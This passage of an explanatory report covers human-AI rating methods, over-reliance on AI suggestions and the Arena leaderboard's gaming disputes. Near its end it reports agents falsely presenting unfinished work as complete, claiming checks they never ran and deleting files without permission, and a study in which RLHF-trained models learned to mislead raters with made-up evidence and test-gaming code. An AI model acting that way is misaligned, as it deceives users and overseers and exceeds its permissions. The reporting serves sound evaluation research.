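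The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Unaided workers recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually, and their majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and people 71.3 per cent. The total works out as follows:

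- The AI was right on about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280 uncertain ones.
- That leaves 1,513 correct verdicts on the sentences it kept.
- People were right on about 200 of the 280.

$$\frac{1{,}513 + 200}{1{,}918} = 89.3\%$$

Routing therefore produced about 31 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, with people judging 15 per cent of the sentences. Routing helped because the AI's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on the uncertain sentences, while people's accuracy fell by only 9.

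The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. However, routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds, so the gain didn't depend on that exact value.

### Evidence helped more than verdicts

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences.

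| Help | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45 per cent is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts followed them, gaining about 15 points when the AI was right and losing about 16 when it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Seeing only the evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did them no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI's search could find useful pages even when its verdict was wrong.

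Evidence was the only form of help that clearly beat working unaided (p = 0.023). Its lead over the full output wasn't statistically significant, so the lack of over-reliance is a stronger reason to prefer it than the 3.5-point difference in the last column.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score, but no evidence, also did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. This happened even though the AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62 per cent and the instructions explained that the score was roughly the chance that the AI was right. The drop was smaller for raters who saw only a verdict, and could be due to chance.

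The experiment shows which screens caused over-reliance, but not why. A likely reason is that a finished argument saves work. Someone who sees only quotations has to decide what they prove, whereas someone who sees "inaccurate" with two citations can just check that it sounds reasonable. Raters relied too much on the AI despite warnings in several places that it could be wrong and a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80 per cent accuracy.

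Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which the AI argued in one panel that a sentence was accurate and in the other that it was inaccurate. Raters didn't over-rely on the debate, but they were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the unaided group. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and many raters may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and neither side could reply to the other, so a better debate might help more.

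### When a suggested verdict is worth showing

Showing raters the AI's verdicts helps more when the AI is usually right. If the effects in the table also held for sentences on which the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts would be right in about 84 per cent of cases, 13 points more often than unaided raters. But the AI alone would be more accurate still, so it would be better to leave the raters out.

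People can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are if they reject enough of its errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers rejected most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones. On most requirements, reviewers with the assistant did better than the assistant alone.

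### Why the help stopped working

Jain and colleagues' best result was 91.3 per cent on all 1,918 sentences. It used the same threshold of 0.62, with a majority vote of raters who saw search results and evidence. These raters were right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 uncertain sentences, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of unaided raters.

However, the two groups weren't equally experienced. The unaided votes came from the first round of the study, while the votes with evidence came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. The researchers acknowledge that practice may have raised the later result.

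A final round gives a fairer comparison, because helped and unaided raters came from the same experienced pool at the same time. Routing to unaided raters now reached 90.3 per cent overall and routing to raters with evidence reached 90.5 per cent, so almost all the benefit of evidence had disappeared. Routing to raters who saw the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, reached 88.9 per cent.

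Unaided raters had become better at the task. Individually, they were now right on 74.1 per cent of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3 per cent in the experiment with ten groups. They had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's selection added little. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters dropping out. The AI's verdicts on these sentences were still right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and seeing the AI's full output lowered raters' accuracy to 70 per cent.

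### From checking facts to comparing responses

Some of this should also apply to pairwise comparisons. When two responses disagree about a fact, as in the example of the moons, a rater needs the same evidence as a fact-checker. The software could look up the claims on which the responses differ and show the evidence beside both responses.

But a comparison also includes matters of taste, which have no correct label. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If the aim is to learn which message to the neighbour people like, an AI verdict can only distort the result. Raters may also find such a verdict harder to resist than one about a fact, because they can't look anything up to refute it. The DeepMind experiments don't test whether they do.

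Showing raters evidence can also change what their votes measure. Raters who have just seen a fact-check will probably give accuracy more weight than an ordinary user would. This helps identify the more reliable model, but it makes the win rate a poorer guide to which model users would choose on their own.

### A less successful test of routing

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up also led by Jain, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on a wider range of tasks, with questions about science, facts, long texts and deceptive behaviour. They set the routing thresholds on one part of the data and measured the results on another 952 items. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9 per cent of these and the human majority on 49.9 per cent. Routing reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of about four items over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish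 this gain from chance.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, so even perfect routing between people and the AI would have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. Confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The raters weren't experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's errors on the science questions.

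The researchers also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 items with low AI confidence, this raised raters' accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 37.7 per cent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the AI had answered correctly. On items it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong because raters did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help. But raters did tend to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

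Splitting questions into smaller ones and giving people only the uncertain parts helped with questions about long texts but failed on deception. For a suspicious conversation about gardening, for example, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

### Labels that a model suggested

A common way to save work is to let a model label the data first and have people correct it. This is a problem if they later use the labels to test that model, because people tend to keep its suggestions.

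Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of AI suggestions with 410 annotators. In their main experiment, annotators read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. They marked which of 20 themes each quote contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a list labelled as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form.

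When annotators worked without help, the majority chose 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87 per cent. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8 per cent to 38 per cent when the suggestions were already highlighted. Annotators with help felt more confident but didn't work faster, though they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

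Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the labels people gave and adds few others.

| Model | Scored against unaided labels | Scored against labels it had suggested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so all of the improvement came from changes in the human labels. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people based decisions about vaccination on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19. Some of the extra labels may be correct, because a suggestion can remind people of a theme they have overlooked. But the themes are subjective, so there is no answer key to check the labels against.

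The same thing can happen in a comparison of responses. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with unaided raters on a share $A$ of pairs, and raters who see its verdict give in on a share $s$ of the disagreements. Measured agreement becomes

$$A' = A + s(1-A)$$

If raters working alone agree with an AI judge on 60 per cent of comparisons, and seeing its verdicts makes them switch in half the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 80 per cent without any improvement in the judge. Agreement between raters will rise too, so a fair test of the judge needs raters who haven't seen its verdicts.

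### What reviewers miss

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people review suggestions when there is a correct answer. Each of the 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports and decided, for each table, whether a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by AI was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. They counted only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

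They randomly varied three things:

- **Effort:** some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion.
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10 per cent.

First impressions and the bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to enter a correction rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions, both wrong and correct. The study's abstract stresses that they missed more errors as a result, but their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and a regression that allowed for other factors found no difference.

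People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who had expressed more scepticism in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate, though fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey. Beck and colleagues also couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain why they did better.

The kind of error had the largest effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82 per cent of mistyped or invented figures and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. If labels reviewed this way are used as the answer key, a model that makes the same conceptual mistake will usually receive credit for it.

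The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. It does suggest making it equally easy to agree and disagree with the AI judge on a comparison screen. If a form requires a written reason only for overruling the judge, raters will probably side with it more often.

### Routing preference pairs

Researchers who split pairwise comparisons between people and an AI judge need to know which of the AI's verdicts are uncertain. One sign is that the verdict changes when they swap the order of the two responses. People could judge those pairs and leave the rest to the AI. However, a biased AI judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders, so people may never see its most systematic errors.

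A random sample can reveal such errors. Suppose a judge gives model K a win rate of 58 per cent on 2,000 pairs. People also judge 300 of these pairs, drawn at random. K wins 51 per cent of the sample by their votes and 57 per cent by the judge's. The judge's figure is 6 points higher than the human one, so a better estimate of K's win rate on all 2,000 pairs is 52 per cent. Pairs chosen because the judge was unsure can't provide this correction, since they leave out the pairs on which it was confident.

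Skywork, an AI company, combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale to train reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million existing preference pairs, many with unreliable labels. They worked in rounds:

1. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, and had to use a search engine to check facts, but they weren't allowed to leave the decision to a language model.
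2. Several language models labelled a larger set. Their prompts included similar pairs that people had already checked.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones.
4. Software then looked for unchecked pairs similar to those on which the reward model had been wrong or unsure, and sent them for labelling in the next round.

In step 4, the number of similar pairs the software fetched depended on $p$, the probability that the reward model gave to the response people had chosen. It fetched eight pairs if $p$ was 0.5 or less, and otherwise $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs for a $p$ of 0.6 and one for a $p$ of 0.9. The software thus used human labels to find where the reward model was weak, and AI labels supplied most of the new training data there.

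After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They processed the rest without people. They kept a pair if the reward model's ranking matched its existing label, and otherwise used language models to judge it. They also filtered the pairs with a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested parts of this method in a single round, measuring the reward model's average score on several benchmarks. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Language models given similar human-checked examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than language models without them.

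The researchers also varied the help that human annotators received. The starting score was 71.0.

| What annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking rules | 74.2 |

This is some of the most direct evidence that help can improve preference labels. Each version used a different set of pairs, and differences between the sets alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the first row may be noise. The gain in the last row is much larger, but it came from several tools and rules together. The experiment can't show how much the language models contributed, or how often annotators copied the models' mistakes.

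### Adding help in a safe order

The studies support some precautions better than others. A team that wants to help its raters could proceed in this order:

1. **Measure raters without help.** Give some of them unaided pairs, chosen at random from the same set. For questions of fact, compare both groups with expert labels. For matters of taste, check whether the help changes the win rate. The evidence for this step is direct, since Schroeder and colleagues could detect the effect of the suggestions only because they had an unaided group.
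2. **Ask for a first answer before showing help.** Saving both answers shows how often raters switch from right to wrong. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which a required first decision reduced over-reliance, but they didn't test it themselves. It also takes longer, and some raters may defend their first answer against good evidence.
3. **Show evidence before any verdict.** The DeepMind experiments directly support showing evidence without a verdict, at least to less experienced raters. They didn't test showing evidence first and a verdict afterwards, so a team that wants to do this should run its own trial.
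4. **Repeat the comparison as raters gain experience.** The final DeepMind round is direct evidence that help can lose its value or become harmful. A new AI model is another reason to check again. If raters are right about 70 per cent of the time, a comparison with 450 independent judgements per group has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is as large as the whole benefit of evidence in the ten-group experiment, so a small check could easily miss the change.

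## Running a public voting site and guarding its rankings

A public voting site has much less control than a research team, which can train its raters and decide which models to compare. Anyone can vote on the site, and developers choose which models to enter. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is the best-known such site. A high place on its leaderboard is good publicity, so developers have a reason to look for any advantage its rules allow.

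### From a prompt to the leaderboard

A visitor types a prompt and votes on the two answers before the site names the models. The vote then has to pass several filters, which Arena describes in its changelog:

- For the most frequently repeated prompts, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and drops the rest. This removes around 10 per cent of all votes.
- It drops conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's identity, for example by asking its name. These make up less than 4 per cent of votes.
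- Since September 2025, it has dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.
- It drops requests that are on the wrong leaderboard, such as requests for an image on the text leaderboard.

The remaining votes go into the Bradley-Terry calculation. The first filter stops a popular riddle from having too much influence, but it also gives common questions less weight than they have in real use.

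Since May 2026, Arena has included comparisons made from ordinary chats in its rankings. These comparisons have longer and harder prompts than the others, so a model's score can change even when the model stays the same.

The site has grown quickly. In April 2025, Arena reported more than 3 million votes, 400 public models and 300 tests of unreleased ones. By June 2026, the totals were over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to *$100M in eight months* by Angelopoulos, chief executive of the company that now runs the site. People voted about once for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations provide no record of which model they preferred. The vote total is far larger than the 9.2 million behind the text leaderboard because it covers all of Arena's leaderboards, including those for images and video.

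### Which models can enter

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models available to the public worldwide. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena publishes its score. Once testing of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result whatever it is.

Different rules apply to unreleased models. They compete under an anonymous label, and the developer receives the results privately. The developer can test several versions at once and withdraw any of them. Every comparison must include at least one public model, and at least 20 per cent of comparisons must be between two public models, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80 per cent.

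Private tests let developers find out what people think of a model before releasing it. But a developer that tests ten versions and publishes one can choose the version with the best score.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) that private testing and other practices had distorted the ranking. They studied about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of these models less often than its rivals.

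"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports which companies made the anonymous models in a random sample of comparisons collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. The sample included 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta versions were on the leaderboard for questions about images. The paper reports none from academic laboratories.

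To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a developer whose versions had an average score of 1,200 and who published only the best one. The paper reports inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in a summary but about 50 points from testing 20 in the description of the simulation.

In a test on the real site, researchers entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

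### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck in the voting makes its measured score either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. If the developer enters the model once, its measured score is 1,200 on average. If it enters two identical copies and publishes the better score, it gets 1,210 unless both copies are unlucky:

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1{,}210 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1{,}190 = 1{,}205$$

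With three copies, the average is 1,207.5. The model is no better, but its published score is too high because the developer kept the lucky results and hid the unlucky ones.

The size of this effect depends on the number of votes. A score based on 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who submitted ten identical copies and kept the best score would gain about 17 points. With 3,000 votes per copy, the gain would be about 10 points.

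Luck alone can't easily produce a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions, since the random error in their scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points. Most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. A developer that tests ten versions may well find one that voters like much more, and its higher score would then be partly deserved, but a rival that can test only one version doesn't get the same chance.

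### Arena's reply

Arena called several of the paper's claims incorrect. It said the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, which is close to the roughly 14 points that the formula above gives for identical copies. It added that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

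Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that noise.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. By its count, that was two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. But a policy open to everyone can still favour companies with more versions to test, and some smaller developers may not have known about it.

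New votes collected after release reduce the inflation, as Arena argued. Suppose luck adds 17 points to a version's score in a private test with 1,000 votes. If the site collects 3,000 more after release and combines all 4,000, about 4 of the extra points remain, and none remain if it drops the test votes.

### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some models far more often than others. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, appeared in more than 3.3 per cent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company makes them, because this gives visitors a better experience.

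When a model appears more often, its developer receives more of the prompts that people type into the site, though the extra appearances don't raise the model's score by themselves. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent. Models whose weights anyone can download had received 38.6 per cent in total, including 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models. Arena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and put it at 40.9 per cent, so the two sides mainly disagreed about which models to count as open.

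These prompts are useful for training because visitors often repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. To test the value of the data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in the share of training data from Arena:

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
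|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. It did not improve the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Arena objected that this was weak evidence about its leaderboard, because an LLM judge decided the results instead of human voters. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact figures. But in October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million of its votes together with rubric scores, and that the model had reached second place on the live leaderboard for generated images. So training on votes can probably help a model rise on the real leaderboard too, at least for images.

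The site can also affect the ranking by retiring models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Votes on a retired model stay in the calculation, but they reflect the prompts of an earlier period. In a simulation, the researchers had four models compete on one kind of task and then mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90 per cent of the time on the first task, but only 20 per cent on the second. When D retired before the tasks changed, B ended up too high in the final ranking. Real changes in the prompts are probably less extreme, but English prompts did fall from over 80 per cent of the total in 2023 to nearly half in early 2025.

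### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known dispute about an Arena score also dates from April 2025, when Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, went straight to second place. People who tried it didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that the version Meta had entered was slightly different from the one it had released and was "optimized for conversationality".

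The voters may have judged that version quite accurately, but its score appeared under the name of a model that people couldn't use. More votes wouldn't have helped, because they would only have measured the wrong version more precisely.

Under Arena's current policy, a developer can have a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before general release, but must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model and tests it again before relisting it. The rule depends partly on the developer's honesty, since outsiders can't easily check whether two versions of a closed model are the same.

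### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has adopted some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish all results, including private ones | Developers receive private results and can withdraw versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no published limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
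| Show models most often where their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list of retired models |

In September 2025, Arena began to mark the score of any model it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model had received enough votes after release. This policy is broader than the plan in Arena's reply, which applied only to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. But it has no stated vote threshold, whereas the plan required 2,000 new votes.

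In July 2025, Arena also revised the extra weight it gives to rarely shown pairs. The change widened the margins of error but doesn't affect how many prompts each developer receives.

Arena continues to change its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In April 2026, it still let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) when they entered a public model. It also gave "new and/or leading" models as examples of those the site might show more often. The newer version contains neither passage, though Arena can still adjust how often models appear.

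### Entering near-copies

A developer can also gain from luck without private tests, by publicly entering several nearly identical versions of a model. Suppose two developers each enter one model, and the models are equally good. Each developer has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If one adds a copy of its model, it has two of the three entries, and its chance rises to about 67 per cent.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can raise or lower their scores. The researchers prove that this second effect is small when there are many votes per pair. Copies therefore usually help a developer whose model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. Arena's top models are close enough for this to matter. When the researchers wrote, the first-place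 model won only 58 per cent of its comparisons with the model in twentieth place.

Their solution is a ranking method called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to rank its own models. If the votes put those models in a different order, all the models involved in the disagreement receive the lowest score among them.

Suppose a developer enters two identical models, K1 and K2, and ranks K1 first. A rival's model, M, scores 1,506.

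| Scores from votes | Ordinary winner | Scores after the correction | Winner after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 1,511, K2 1,502 | K1 | No change | K1 |
| K1 1,502, K2 1,511 | K2 | K1 1,502, K2 1,502 | M |

In both cases, the developer's best corrected score is K1's score from the votes. A lucky score for K2 no longer helps, so the developer's chance of winning is about the same as if it had entered K1 alone. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer can gain at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$ by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, where $s$ is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes per pair would halve this limit.

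The method penalizes developers that misjudge their own models. If K2 is better but the developer ranks it second, K2 loses the points by which it beats K1. Such errors seem likely when two versions are close, although the method still made the overall ranking more accurate in the researchers' simulations. The method also assumes that every entry is public. A developer could still test ten versions privately and enter only the best, so the method would work best together with a limit on private tests. Arena's policy doesn't require developers to rank their models.

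People can also try to manipulate rankings by voting dishonestly, which is one reason for sites to filter out unusual voting patterns.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and announced in spring 2025 that it was becoming a company. That September, it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results based on feedback from Arena's users. In June 2026, Angelopoulos reported annualised revenue of $100 million, which is what the company would earn in a year if sales continued at the same rate. Sales may not continue at that rate because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, customers pay for what they use and the income isn't recurring.

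Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round.

Arena has a conflict of interest because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. It could favour a customer without changing any votes, because it decides how many versions it has room to test, how often each model appears, when to retire a model and which corrections go into the scores. Small choices of this kind can matter when the leading models are a few points apart. None of the sources discussed here shows that Arena has changed a score for a paying customer. The private tests that Singh and colleagues criticised took place before the paid service existed, so a site can favour large developers even if they don't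 pay it.

Arena's main safeguards are its published policy, its changelog, the public code for its rankings and the rule that nobody can stop a test of a public model. It also releases some of its data so that outsiders can check the ranking calculation, but they can't check whether Arena treated every model equally in the data it hasn't released.

Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, from the investment research firm Sacra, argues that a loss of trust would hurt Arena more than it would hurt competitors that use public rankings to advertise other services, because Arena's leaderboard is the product its customers have to trust. This should discourage obvious favouritism, but it is less likely to prevent small advantages that outsiders would find hard to detect. An independent auditor with access to all the votes and private tests could check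 for those.

### From votes to agent sessions

Much of Arena's newer work is on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In June 2026, it launched an agent leaderboard that doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena reports that sessions in one week averaged 16.5 tool calls, and that in 8 per cent of sessions the model was processing at least a million tokens by the final turn.

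A single vote isn't well suited to comparing agents on a task like building a website, where the user will usually correct the agent several times along the way. The user would have to supervise two projects, and after a few different corrections the agents would no longer be doing the same task. A vote at the end also wouldn't show whether the losing agent misunderstood the request, ignored a correction or broke something in the last step.

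Arena instead assigns each session a model at random and measures what happens. It started with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixes a mistake when the user points it out
- how quickly it recovers from an error on the command line
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

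Leaving aside the extra weight that Arena gives to recent sessions, a model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average for all $M$ models:

$$\text{effect}_m = \bar{Y}_m - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_k$$

If three models succeed in 70, 60 and 50 per cent of their sessions, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena then averages the effects across the signals. Each user sees only one agent, so some models will get stricter users or harder tasks. With random assignment and enough sessions, these differences should mostly even out. On 13 August 2026, after about 1.8 million sessions, Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 at 12.2 points above average, at a cost of $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 10.9 points above average, at a cost of $1.38 per task.

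Choosing good signals is difficult, and Arena has already had to revise two of its original five. The correction signal measured only how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Suppose model K makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 1, while model M makes 20 and fixes 16. M would score 80 per cent and K 50 per cent, although K left one mistake unfixed and M left four. Since September 2026, the signal has also rewarded models for getting things right the first time. In October, Arena made a similar change to the command-line signal and began using an LLM judge to decide which errors were the agent's fault, so the judge's mistakes can now affect the ranking.

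Users' reactions also depend on what they notice. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone and present the result as complete. A user who doesn't check may praise the work and mark it as a success. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to track deceptive claims of this kind and unauthorised actions. Across the 27 models and 90,000 sessions it covered, even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

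Arena revised its agent rankings again in November and now has separate indexes for coding, other work and chat. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and about 1.06 million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 more than the next model.

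## Checking whether preferred answers are useful

A vote between two responses can mislead in the same way as a user's praise for an agent's unfinished work. R-23 may have chosen the left-hand message to the neighbour because it sounded friendly, because the early start at work seemed true, or because the neighbour seemed likely to turn the music down. We can't tell from the vote whether the user will still be glad of the message in a month, when the neighbour may have realised that the early start was untrue because nobody leaves the flat before nine.

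Researchers can test each of these by pairing votes with a different measure:

| What a vote may reflect | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| The rater liked the response | How people react to such responses outside the experiment |
| The rater believed it was correct | An answer key, a test or an expert's check |
| It helped with the task | Whether people who use it succeed, and how long they take |
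| It left the user better off | What has happened, and what the user thinks, days or weeks later |

Ideally, the votes and the outcomes come from the same responses. If they come from different tasks, a mismatch may only mean that the tasks differed.

### Correct or just convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared what raters believed with what was true, before and after training on human approval. They used two tasks:

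- **Reading:** the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
- **Programming:** the model wrote a Python program. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run their own tests.

People without a time limit had already established the right answers to the reading questions, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests. The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with one based on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had usually tried only two or three simple ones.

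| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate before | Raters' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models got hardly any more answers right. Raters who guessed on the reading task would have been wrong half the time, and the first model's arguments made them do worse than that. On questions that this model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 41.0 per cent of its answers before and 65.1 per cent after. The trained models learned to pick out or make up supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests raters were likely to try.

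The raters had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people about 15 minutes, though few visitors to a public voting site spend even three minutes checking an answer. The models were also small ones from 2023, and raters judged one response at a time, so the error rates themselves won't apply to today's comparisons. The more general risk is that approval becomes a worse measure of correctness once a model has trained on it.

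### How much accuracy counts in a vote

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much accuracy matters to Arena's voters. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of each response from 0 to 10 in about 128,000 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025. They then fitted a regression like the one used for style control, but added accuracy and allowed voters to differ in what they value.

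Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mainly by sinking bad answers. A voter with average tastes picks a response scored 7 over an otherwise similar one scored 3 in 73 per cent of cases, but picks a perfect response over one scored 7 in only 57 per cent. Length is worth slightly more than those last three points. A response one standard deviation longer, which in these data is roughly three times as long, wins 60 per cent of the time. On the regression's log-odds scale, the extra length adds 0.39 and the drop from 10 to 7 costs 0.29, so the longer, less accurate response should win with probability

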